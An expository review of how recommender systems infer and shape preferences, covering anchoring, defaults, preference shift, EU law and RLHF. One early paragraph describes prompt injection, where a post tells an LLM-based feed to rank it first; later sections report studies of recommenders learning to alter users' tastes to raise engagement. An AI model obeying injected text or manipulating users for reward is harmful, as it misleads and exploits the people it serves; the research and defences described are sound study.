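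Other defences limit the weight of any one account or give less weight to new ones. They work if accounts are expensive to create and maintain, but they also reduce the influence of genuine newcomers. Counting only purchases deters cheats only if buying the product costs them more than the promotion is worth. X counts a negative reaction only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. This works if attackers cannot easily get the post into their own feeds. Random surveys are partly protected because an attacker cannot choose which videos the operator will ask about.

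Feeds that use a language model to read posts are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that needs no fake accounts. An author includes text in a post that the model mistakes for an instruction, such as a request to rank the post first. Lazar and colleagues count this among the unsolved problems of such feeds. To resist it, the model has to follow the user's written instructions and treat posts only as material to judge, even though both reach it as text.

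## How defaults, order and displayed ratings shape choices

Users who deliberately steer a recommender already know what they want, but others form a preference only while choosing or answering questions, so the layout of the options helps determine it. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, and Felfernig considers them the usual case among users of recommender systems.

### Preferences formed while choosing

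In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found some of the best-known evidence that the preferences people express depend on how they are asked. Suppose one gamble offers a 90 per cent chance of 10 euros and another a 10 per cent chance of 90 euros. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. One explanation is that people focus more on the chance of winning when they choose and more on the size of the prize when they set a price. A researcher cannot tell from these answers which method is right.

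A constructed preference is easy to confuse with a settled preference that someone measured badly, or with one that changes over months. If the car buyer who kept the default wheels has always wanted black ones and never found the menu, a better measurement would recover her preference. If she likes silver now and tires of it by next spring, two good measurements would agree if taken on the same day but not if taken a year apart. But if she constructs the preference, she may pick whichever colour comes first, even on the same day and with the whole menu in view. The average of many such answers would depend on how often each layout appeared.

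Researchers can test whether people choose from a fixed ranking without asking anyone twice. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking of four investments. Anyone who picks mixed funds from a list that includes shares would also pick them if shares were missing, because removing a lower-ranked option doesn't change which one ranks highest. Adding shares could therefore never raise the proportion of people who choose mixed funds.

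Teppan and Felfernig tested how adding an option changes investment choices among students in Austria, in a paper in Felfernig, Chen and Mandl (2011), *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*. The participants imagined having 5,000 euros to invest. One group could choose public bonds, gold or mixed funds, and another could also choose shares, which had a higher return and a much higher risk. Significantly more people chose mixed funds when shares were on the list. A third group saw a savings account instead of shares, and more of them chose bonds, although that difference could more easily be due to chance. Teppan and Felfernig attribute both results to people's dislike of extremes, since each added option made the one closest to it a compromise.

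The money was imaginary, and people may take more care with their own. The list may also have informed the students. One who knows little about investing could reasonably conclude from the presence of shares that mixed funds are a moderate risk. Her dislike of risk would stay the same, but her belief about mixed funds would change. Either way, an operator would be wrong to read her choice as a fixed liking for mixed funds.

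### Ratings that pull other ratings

Many services display a predicted rating next to a film or product. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate films they had already rated. When people saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with their earlier ones. When the researchers displayed a "prediction" one point above or below a person's earlier rating, the new rating tended to move in the same direction. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little.

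Those participants were recalling films, so the number may have filled gaps in their memory. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people something new. Their first study analysed the ratings of 206 people who watched the same episode of a little-known comedy. Most participants saw a made-up prediction of 4.5 or 1.5 on a five-point scale. The researchers told some of them that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative. The table gives the average ratings.

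| Displayed prediction | Seen before the episode | Seen after the episode | Seen before, from an untested system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |
| Difference | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The difference in the first column is 0.71 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. For the untested system, the researchers report a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, although their averages imply about 0.27. Their conclusion that people rely less on a system they have less reason to trust is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, the gap between 0.70 and 0.25 could be due to chance.

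A displayed rating affected viewers' own ratings about as much when they saw it after the episode as when they saw it before. A rating seen afterwards cannot have changed how much they enjoyed watching, so the anchor probably acts when people turn an experience into a number. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the journal version of this research, describes the displayed rating as an anchor for a constructed preference. The results also fit a simpler account, in which viewers know how much they liked the episode but are unsure whether that deserves three stars or four. Checking whether the high-anchor group chose to watch more episodes would help decide between these accounts.

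In the second study, 197 people watched programmes that a working recommender had picked for them. Some saw its real prediction, some saw it raised by 1.5 points, and others saw it lowered by 1.5 points. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the real prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group, a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. In the third study, 61 people rated jokes, and each saw predictions altered by between −1.5 and +1.5 points. On average, their ratings moved 0.35 points for every point of alteration. The effect varied a great deal from person to person, and a few people's ratings moved away from the displayed number.

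The recommender then uses these ratings as data. Suppose it predicts 4 for a film that a viewer would rate 3 if she saw no prediction. If this accidental error shifts her rating as much as the altered predictions did in the joke study, she gives the film 3.35. The prediction then appears to be off by only 0.65 points instead of 1. Adomavicius and colleagues add that someone could exploit this effect. If a shop raised every prediction by one point, real customers' ratings would rise by about a third of a point.

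The joke study also suggests that showing people a prediction makes a system look only slightly more accurate. The published averages and standard deviations imply a typical gap between rating and prediction of 0.99 points when people saw the unaltered prediction and 1.07 when they saw none. The second figure comes from jokes at the end of a session, so the comparison is rough.

Changing how ratings are displayed can partly reduce the bias. *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, tested seven designs, and none removed the bias completely. In Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, Bockstedt explained that precise numbers have the strongest effect and that stars or thumbs without a number have considerably less. An operator could also hide the predicted rating until the user has rated the item.

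A user's own earlier ratings can also act as anchors. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found that people on two rating sites tended to give a low rating after a low one and a high rating after a high one. The tendency weakened as the number of ratings between the two grew. Some of it may arise because people rate similar films one after another.

### Order and defaults in configurators

A default is the option that applies if the customer does nothing. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (2010), Levav, Heitmann and colleagues used three field experiments to test how defaults interact with the order of the menus. People configured cars and made-to-measure suits, some starting with the attributes that had the most options and others with those that had the fewest. The order affected how likely they were to accept the default, which changed the design of the suits and both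 the design and price of the cars. John Tierney's 2011 *New York Times* article on decision fatigue gives the average price difference as more than 1,500 euros per car.

*Order in Product Customization Decisions* explains this by mental depletion. People who start with the long menus have less capacity left for later decisions, even easy ones, while people who start with the short menus show little sign of tiring. A seller could therefore raise revenue by putting the long menus first and preselecting expensive options in the later ones. Psychologists have since often failed to reproduce depletion in the laboratory, so the explanation is less secure than the effect itself, which the researchers established by changing the order themselves.

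A configurator that adds up a utility for each attribute cannot represent this result, because a sum is the same in any order. If it were trained on choices by customers who saw the wheels last, it would infer a preference for the default wheels that customers who saw the wheels first might not show.

Defaults also matter when there is only one decision and changing it takes one click. In *Defaults, Framing, and Privacy* (2002), Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they would accept messages about further surveys. About half agreed when they had to tick a box to receive the messages, compared with nearly everyone when they had to tick a box to refuse them. An operator with only the second form would have concluded that almost all its users wanted the messages. Some people may not have read the question, and others may not have cared enough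 to click.

### When 70 per cent keep the default

Suppose a car configurator preselects silver wheels and 70 per cent of customers keep them. A system that learns from completed designs would infer that 70 per cent of customers want silver. The operator can check this by randomly starting half of new customers with silver wheels and the other half with black ones at the same price.

Let s be the share of customers who choose silver whichever colour the configurator preselects, and k the share who keep whatever they start with. Everyone else chooses black in both cases. Then

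share choosing silver when silver is the default = s + k

share choosing silver when black is the default = s

If 70 per cent choose silver in both groups, k is zero, the default makes no difference, and the system was right. If only 30 per cent choose silver when black is the default, then s is 0.3 and k is 0.4, so 30 per cent of customers always choose silver, 30 per cent always choose black, and 40 per cent keep whichever colour is the default. The calculation assumes that nobody rejects a colour because the configurator preselected it. If some people do, k is an underestimate.

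The experiment separates choices that depend on the default from choices that don't, but it doesn't show what the 40 per cent who keep the default want. Some may be indifferent, and some may prefer black too weakly to open the menu. Others may never have seen the menu, or may have taken the default as the maker's advice. The share of customers who prefer silver could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. People who care about wheels may have different tastes from people who don't, so the operator can't safely assume that those who keep the default would split evenly, as the others do.

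Further experiments can narrow down why customers keep the default. The operator could tell a random group that the configurator picked the colour by chance. If far fewer of them keep it, many customers had been treating the default as advice. Showing another group both colours side by side, so that switching takes one tap, would show how much effort matters. A third group could start with no colour selected and have to choose one. If 60 per cent of this group chose silver, that would suggest three quarters of those who keep the silver default lean towards silver. However, requiring a choice is also a way of presenting the options, and a customer with no opinion about wheels may form one on the spot.

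Without such an experiment, the first default determines what the system learns. If silver is the first default, the system records 70 per cent of customers choosing it and keeps preselecting it, even though the same customers would have chosen black at the same rate had black come first. This error does not shrink as the system records more choices. The error in a mistaken film prediction does tend to shrink as more ratings come in, because viewers move their ratings only part of the way towards the prediction.

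Personalised defaults make it harder to infer preferences from choices. Dieckmann, Wentzel and Mendl-Heinisch (2020), in *When the First Is Not the Worst*, used a fictional configurator to show that tailored starting designs can strengthen the default effect. Customers may keep a tailored design because it suits them, or because they assume that a tailored design must suit them. An operator could test which explanation applies by giving some customers a design tailored to somebody else.

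### Whether a true preference lies underneath

Economists disagree about how to judge what is good for someone whose choice depends on the default. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel still rely on choices, but record the conditions of each choice, such as the default or the order, separately from the options. Their main rule is that x is better than y for a person if, under all the conditions that count, she never chooses y when x is available. Silver is better for the 30 per cent who always choose silver, and black for the 30 per cent who always choose black. The rule does not rank the two for the other 40 per cent.

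Bernheim and Rangel reduce the number of undecided cases by discarding choices made under suspect conditions. They identify these conditions from evidence about how the person processed information, for example that she did not notice an option or misunderstood what it would do. If the log shows that a customer never opened the wheels menu, the operator could leave out her "choice" of silver. The remaining choices may then agree, but they may still conflict, since a customer can read the whole menu carefully and keep silver one day and choose black the next.

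In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the broader idea that removing people's errors reveals their true preferences. They argue that this idea treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without any psychological evidence that such an agent exists. They imagine someone with perfect reasoning, memory and self-control in a cafeteria. Whether he wants cake or fruit may still depend on which is at the front of the counter. Logic does not determine how much he should want either, so his change of mind need not be a mistake.

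This objection is strong for matters of taste, such as the colour of wheels, but weaker when someone is wrong about a fact. A phone user might leave location sharing on because she thinks the setting affects only maps, when it also lets an advertiser track her. She has then made an error, even if she has no settled preference about privacy. An operator can discard that choice without claiming to know what she would want after perfect reflection.

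Bernheim and Rangel need not assume a true preference either, because they define what is better for a person by her choices. If a careful customer's choices still conflict, their rule does not rank the options, and Infante and colleagues would not expect further evidence to settle the matter. Sugden instead judges an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people, whatever they then choose. A configurator built on that principle would display the other wheels and their prices next to the default and make them easy to select. Its designer would still have to decide whether to preselect a colour, and could not justify preselecting silver by claiming that 70 per cent of customers want it.

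## Changed preferences and manipulation

People who form a preference while reading a menu may form a different one the next day. Recommenders can also have slower and more lasting effects. A preference shift is a change in a user's preferences over time, whether or not the system caused it. If the system caused it, the fifth premise fails, and an operator who measures what users want is partly measuring the effects of its own earlier recommendations.

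A preference shift can be welcome or unwelcome. Consider three people who have used a video app for two months:

- A man who ignored jazz at first has heard some every day and now looks for it himself.
- A woman who came for football highlights has moved on to videos about betting odds, and now watches gambling videos most evenings.
- A teenager who used to watch six kinds of video now watches only car restorations, and the app predicts his clicks almost perfectly.

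In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. All three people's preferences have changed, but it is less clear which of them have been manipulated.

### What counts as manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

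A system has an incentive to change its users if doing so increases its reward in training. This could be true in all three cases if the reward is viewing time. It is also true of software that chooses maths exercises and is rewarded when students improve. That software would be useless if it didn't change students' beliefs, so an incentive to change users is not by itself manipulation.

Intent is harder to define for software. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. One possible test is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. If gambling videos stopped leading to longer visits later, a recommender that had shown them for that reason would switch to something else, while one that had shown them at random would carry on. The test separates a systematic pattern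 from an accident, but outsiders can rarely run it. The distinction also makes no difference to the woman who now watches gambling videos, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that designers are responsible in either case.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. Ashton and Franklin disagree, because people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a guilt trip, which can work on someone who recognises it. The woman may likewise know exactly why the app shows her gambling videos and still find them hard to resist.

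Whether a change harms someone depends on what would otherwise have happened. The woman is probably worse off than she would have been without the app, but the teenager may be just as happy with one kind of video as he was with six. People also disagree about which changes are harmful, especially political ones.

A workable definition for recommenders is that a system manipulates a user's preference if it changes the preference because doing so increases its reward, and the user would not accept the change, or how it came about, if she understood it. Under this definition, the user judges whether the change is harmful, and manipulation does not require secrecy. The jazz listener has not been manipulated if he is glad of his new taste and of how he got it. The woman has been manipulated if she would reject her new taste and the app kept showing her gambling videos because they led to more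 viewing. The teenager may never have noticed the change in his preferences, so his case stays open until someone asks him.

### Why a long horizon rewards changing the user

A recommender that maximises engagement over many visits can gain by changing what people like. Suppose a viewer watches documentaries for 10 minutes a visit. If the app shows her gambling videos instead, she watches for only 8 minutes on each of the first five visits, but then her taste changes and she watches for 15 minutes on every later visit. Over 20 visits, she would watch 265 minutes of gambling videos (5 × 8 + 15 × 15), compared with 200 minutes of documentaries.

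Reinforcement learning can find this strategy without any explicit model of her preferences. It only has to detect that showing gambling videos early tends to precede long visits later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give several reasons why some preferences produce more engagement than others. The service may have more content to satisfy them, strong preferences may lead to more viewing than mild ones, and some users are easier to predict.

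A system that ranks only by the next response compares 10 minutes with 8 and shows documentaries every time. Later visits don't affect its ranking, so in theory it has no incentive to change her taste. It can still change her taste by accident. If gambling videos produced 11 minutes today, the system would show them for that reason, and her taste would still change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

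Ranking by long-term results discourages misleading titles, but it also gives the recommender more opportunity to improve those results by changing users' preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect such slow influence to be harder to detect than clickbait.

### How selection can bring the incentive back

Krueger and colleagues tested whether designers can remove the incentive by rewarding a system only for its immediate results. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depended on its own previous move.

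| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but a learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like a recommender giving up some viewing today to change what the user watches tomorrow. Standard learners that counted only the current reward almost never learned to cooperate, which is what their designers intended.

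The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the reward was the same. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier moves, so it tends to score well at selection time. Cooperation was more common when the intervals between selections were short.

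Cooperation also emerged without selection among learners. In three of five runs with a single learner, Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner usually repeats its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the higher rewards from earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers used the service more if the top article interested them. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of reader was left. A system that predicts clicks can therefore become more accurate partly by losing the people whose clicks are hard to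 predict. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only when recommenders were right more than 60 per cent of the time.

The researchers built these effects on readers into the simulation, so it cannot show how strong they are in reality. They also tested selection among competing learners, which differs from retraining one model on new logs. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning might create similar pressure on real services. This is most plausible when an operator compares several versions in A/B tests and keeps the one with the best retention. If a version has the best retention because it changed its users' tastes during the test, the operator will keep it without knowing why it did better.

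Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that if a learner changes its users, the next learner gets the benefit. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### A preference that follows the recommendations

Even a very simple recommender can change preferences if people come to like what they see. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a user's preferences by a vector p and an item by a vector q, both of length 1. The dot product p·q is how much she likes the item, from −1 to 1. After she consumes it, her preferences become

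p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how easily they change. If she likes the item, her preferences move towards it. If she dislikes it, they move away.

Suppose η is 0.1 and she starts with a slight liking of 0.2 for an item. If the service recommends only that item, her liking rises to 0.47 after 10 recommendations, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. If she had started at −0.2, the same 30 recommendations would have lowered it to −0.96.

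In this model, a recommender can get excellent ratings by finding something the user likes a little and recommending it repeatedly, even if it never finds out what she likes best. If the operator then measured her preferences, the recommendations would match them almost perfectly. The model leaves out people's boredom with repetition, so a real service would be unlikely to succeed with a single item. But a good match is still weak evidence that the recommender adapted to the user, because the recommendations may have changed her preferences.

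Dean and Morgenstern therefore consider a different goal, keeping users' preferences close to where they started. They prove that a suitable mixture of items can approximately achieve this if the catalogue is varied enough, because the items shift preferences in different directions. The system must also estimate the initial preferences, which is difficult because each recommendation it makes to learn them may change them. Users can also protect their own preferences, and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to do so.

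Keeping preferences fixed would prevent the woman's move to gambling videos, but it would also stop the man from developing a taste for jazz. A designer who wants to allow welcome changes needs a way to tell them apart from unwelcome ones.

### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that operators estimate the preference shifts a new recommender would cause before releasing it. Their method has four steps.

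1. Learn how preferences change. The operator trains a neural network on logs of what the service showed people and what they chose. From each user's history, the network estimates her preferences at the next step. A separate formula, which the designer has to assume, turns those preferences into a probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones.

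2. Simulate the new recommender. The new system picks a list for a simulated user, the network predicts her choice, and the program adds that choice to her history. Repeating this many times shows where users' preferences would probably go.

3. Choose some "safe shifts" for comparison. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use two: no change from the user's initial preferences, and the change that would occur if she received random recommendations. They call the second her natural preference shift.

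4. Penalise departures from the safe shifts. They train the recommender to maximise

V(current) + a × V(initial) + b × V(natural)

summed over all the items the user chooses. Each V is an item's value according to one version of her preferences, and a and b are weights, which they set to give all three terms equal importance.

For example, suppose a gambling video is worth 0.9 to a viewer under her current preferences, 0.1 under her initial ones and 0.2 under those she would have developed with random recommendations. A documentary is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, respectively. A system that uses only current preferences picks the gambling video. The penalised system adds the three values, which gives 1.2 for the gambling video and 1.6 for the documentary, so it picks the documentary.

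Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the total value of each user's choices, averaged over 1,000 users.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
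| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system produced the most engagement, but what users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The one-step system changed users in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty to the long-term system kept users much closer to both baselines and cut engagement by 30 per cent, a reduction that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call slight, though a commercial operator might disagree.

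The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained on that same sum. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-term system would gain from manipulation, because users with certain preferences behaved more predictably and the system gained more from them. The results show that the penalty can work where the problem exists, but they don't measure how common the problem is.

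The systems in the table trained on the true rules by which users' preferences changed, which no real operator knows. When the researchers used the learned network instead, the penalty still greatly improved the long-term system, raising its true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. However, the network overestimated the sum for the unpenalised long-term system in the table, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33. Its estimates still ranked the systems correctly, but an operator relying on them would have underestimated the problem. Real preferences also change for more complicated reasons, so a real service would probably need much more varied data.

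The choice of baseline is the method's main weakness. Random recommendations are meant to approximate having no recommender, but they also influence people. If 30 per cent of a catalogue is gambling videos, about 30 per cent of a random feed will be too, and the method will treat any interest in gambling that users develop from it as natural. An operator could compare the new system with a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no app at all, and each comparison could produce a different result. The jazz listener might never have come to like jazz from a random feed, so the method could penalise a change he welcomes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will sometimes penalise harmless systems.

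### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that no baseline can solve this problem, because whether a shift is welcome depends on the user's meta-preferences (preferences about her own preferences). One user may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure and wish she didn't. Another may dislike exercise and wish he liked it. A recommender that makes both users keener on what they already like moves the first away from the person she wants to be and doesn't help the second change.

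People can also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. A man might be happy to grow fond of jazz by listening to it, but object if a music app had played it only when he was tired and least likely to skip it.

This suggests a service could ask for consent. Ashton and Franklin compare it to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. An app might tell the woman that people who watch several videos about betting odds often go on to watch gambling videos every day, and ask whether she wants to see more. A service could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that they can reject a preference they don't recognise as their own. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, but add that a platform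 has a conflict of interest if people want to spend less.

Meta-preferences are probably more stable than ordinary ones, but a system could change them too. If the woman comes to think of herself as a gambler, she may approve of her new taste when the app asks about it. Asking beforehand avoids this, but then she has to judge a preference she has never had. An operator could ask both before and after, and be cautious if her answers differ.

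Franklin and colleagues note that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so someone who vaguely wishes she liked opera may still want to hear pop. Guilty pleasures show the same difficulty because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, a person can have one without wanting to lose it.

### Evidence from real users

Many experiments show that recommenders affect what people do, but far fewer show an effect on what people prefer. In a five-week test at Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues gave eight groups of about a million users extra recommendations from one category each, such as films or series. A test like this can measure what people watch while the recommendations are different, but not whether their tastes have changed.

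Even a lasting change in behaviour may not reflect a change in the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this largely to the recommender, which had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and then changed their feeds. An analyst who saw only the clicks could have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

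Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring preferences outside the feed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that did this with 8,883 people on a website that resembled YouTube. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from lists of four. Some participants saw lists in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched, while others saw evenly balanced lists. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not.

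The recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their political attitudes. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from the Computational Social Science Lab at Penn, reports that participants watched for 23 minutes on average. The results are good evidence against rapid mass radicalisation, but Liu, Hu and colleagues did not test long-term exposure and could not rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups.

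Small effects are also hard to detect in a single session. Experiments of this size would probably miss a shift of 0.02 standard deviations per session. Such shifts would be large if they accumulated over 50 sessions but would hardly matter if each one faded within a day, and a one-session experiment can't show which happens.

A longer experiment on X did find changes in opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these, 4,965 completed the study. The table shows the effects of switching in each direction, in standard deviations. Positive figures for opinions mean more conservative views.

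| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Opinions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Party loyalty and hostility between parties | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on led people who had previously used the chronological feed to give more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and made their views on the war in Ukraine more favourable to Russia. It also increased the share who followed at least one conservative account from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent. Some of them may have discovered accounts they would always have liked, so the new follows alone do not show that their preferences changed. The survey answers are better evidence because the researchers collected them outside the feed, although the answers reflect beliefs about events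 as well as preferences.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect because people kept following the accounts they had found through it. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found no detectable effect on political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, although engagement fell. If the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, removing it for a few weeks will not reveal its earlier effect on them.

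However, the two columns of the table describe different people. Only 24 per cent of participants used the chronological feed before the study, and they had chosen it themselves. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education, but people who reject the standard feed may still react to it differently. The effects on opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

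Seven weeks may have been too short for party loyalty to change. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Feelings towards opponents can change sooner if researchers target those feelings directly. In another experiment on X, moving posts hostile to political opponents up or down the feed affected how people felt about the other party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions that the experiment took place at the height of the 2024 election campaign and measured only short-term effects.

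Gauthier and colleagues' experiment is evidence that a real recommender can change people's opinions. It does not show that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts because changing people's opinions would make them more engaged. The algorithm could have promoted those posts because they immediately attracted more replies, or because of decisions by X's staff. To test the incentive argument, researchers would need to compare a long-term recommender with a one-step recommender on the same service and measure users' preferences outside the feed for several months.

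### How the law treats manipulative design

Laws against manipulation differ on whether it requires intent, concealment or harm. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

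The word "purposefully" is difficult to apply to a recommender that learned its behaviour from data. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, writing before the Act was final, took the word to require intent, which would exclude systems that manipulate people only incidentally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing intent to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. The last of these resembles negligence, and an operator could hardly call an effect unforeseeable if its own tests had predicted it.

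Significant harm may be just as hard to establish. *Manipulation and the AI Act* notes that someone who spends an evening on unwanted scrolling might lose only the chance to do the laundry, but over time the lost hours can add up to years. A court would have to decide whether to assess the harm from a single evening or the cumulative harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act covers more ordinary design choices. It prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. This rule does not require proof of intent or significant harm.

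In the United States, most state and federal laws on deceptive trade do not require intent. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues report that courts still treat intent as important evidence, and that there is little precedent on what it means for an algorithm. Courts also often ask whether a practice would mislead a reasonable person. This test is hard to apply when each user sees a different feed and the operator may not be able to reconstruct what any user saw.

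These rules protect people's decisions, but none of them directly addresses whether a service has changed what its users like. The Digital Services Act comes closest, by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling. Choosing that version can limit further personalised influence, but in the experiment on X, switching the algorithm off for seven weeks did not measurably change people's opinions.

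## Comparison with learning from human preferences in advanced AI

Companies that build AI assistants must also infer what people want from limited evidence. A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself teach it to give useful answers. Many developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot judge every answer the model produces during training, so developers use a sample of human judgements to train a reward model, which scores the rest. Platforms do something similar when they use a few thousand survey answers to predict how users would respond about every video.

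### How RLHF works

The InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used three steps.

1. Demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them.

2. Comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. From rankings for about 33,000 prompts, a reward model learned to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score.

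3. Reinforcement learning. The language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise was

reward − λ ln(P_new / P_old)

where P_old is the probability of the answer after the first step, P_new is its probability now, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward model.

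AI developers still use preference data in 2026, but human comparisons are only one source of reward. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among its text data, without specifying there whether people or AI systems supplied the preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that an AI judge can replace a human one at much lower cost, but that any bias in the judge can distort training. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and code automatically against a known solution or tests.

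*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) notes that such checks are hard to apply to open-ended tasks. That project trained a preference model to predict which of two items a community had received better. Like a recommender, the model learned from behaviour that occurred anyway. Other developers write down criteria for a good answer. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all report using such criteria, but often document them only partly.

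The term RLHF has also become looser. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses it to mean training against an existing reward model without collecting new human judgements. Outsiders cannot tell from the term alone how much a developer relies on people's comparisons.

### The shared formula

Researchers commonly model the comparisons with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes:

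P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here r_i and r_j are the scores of two answers. If they are 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the first. The InstructGPT researchers trained their reward model by minimising −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), averaged over the pairs. Bayesian personalised ranking maximises ln σ of the same kind of difference, so the two methods fit the same formula to different data. Only differences between scores matter here too, so the researchers set the zero point by giving the contractors' demonstrations an average score of 0.

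The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With two options, this gives

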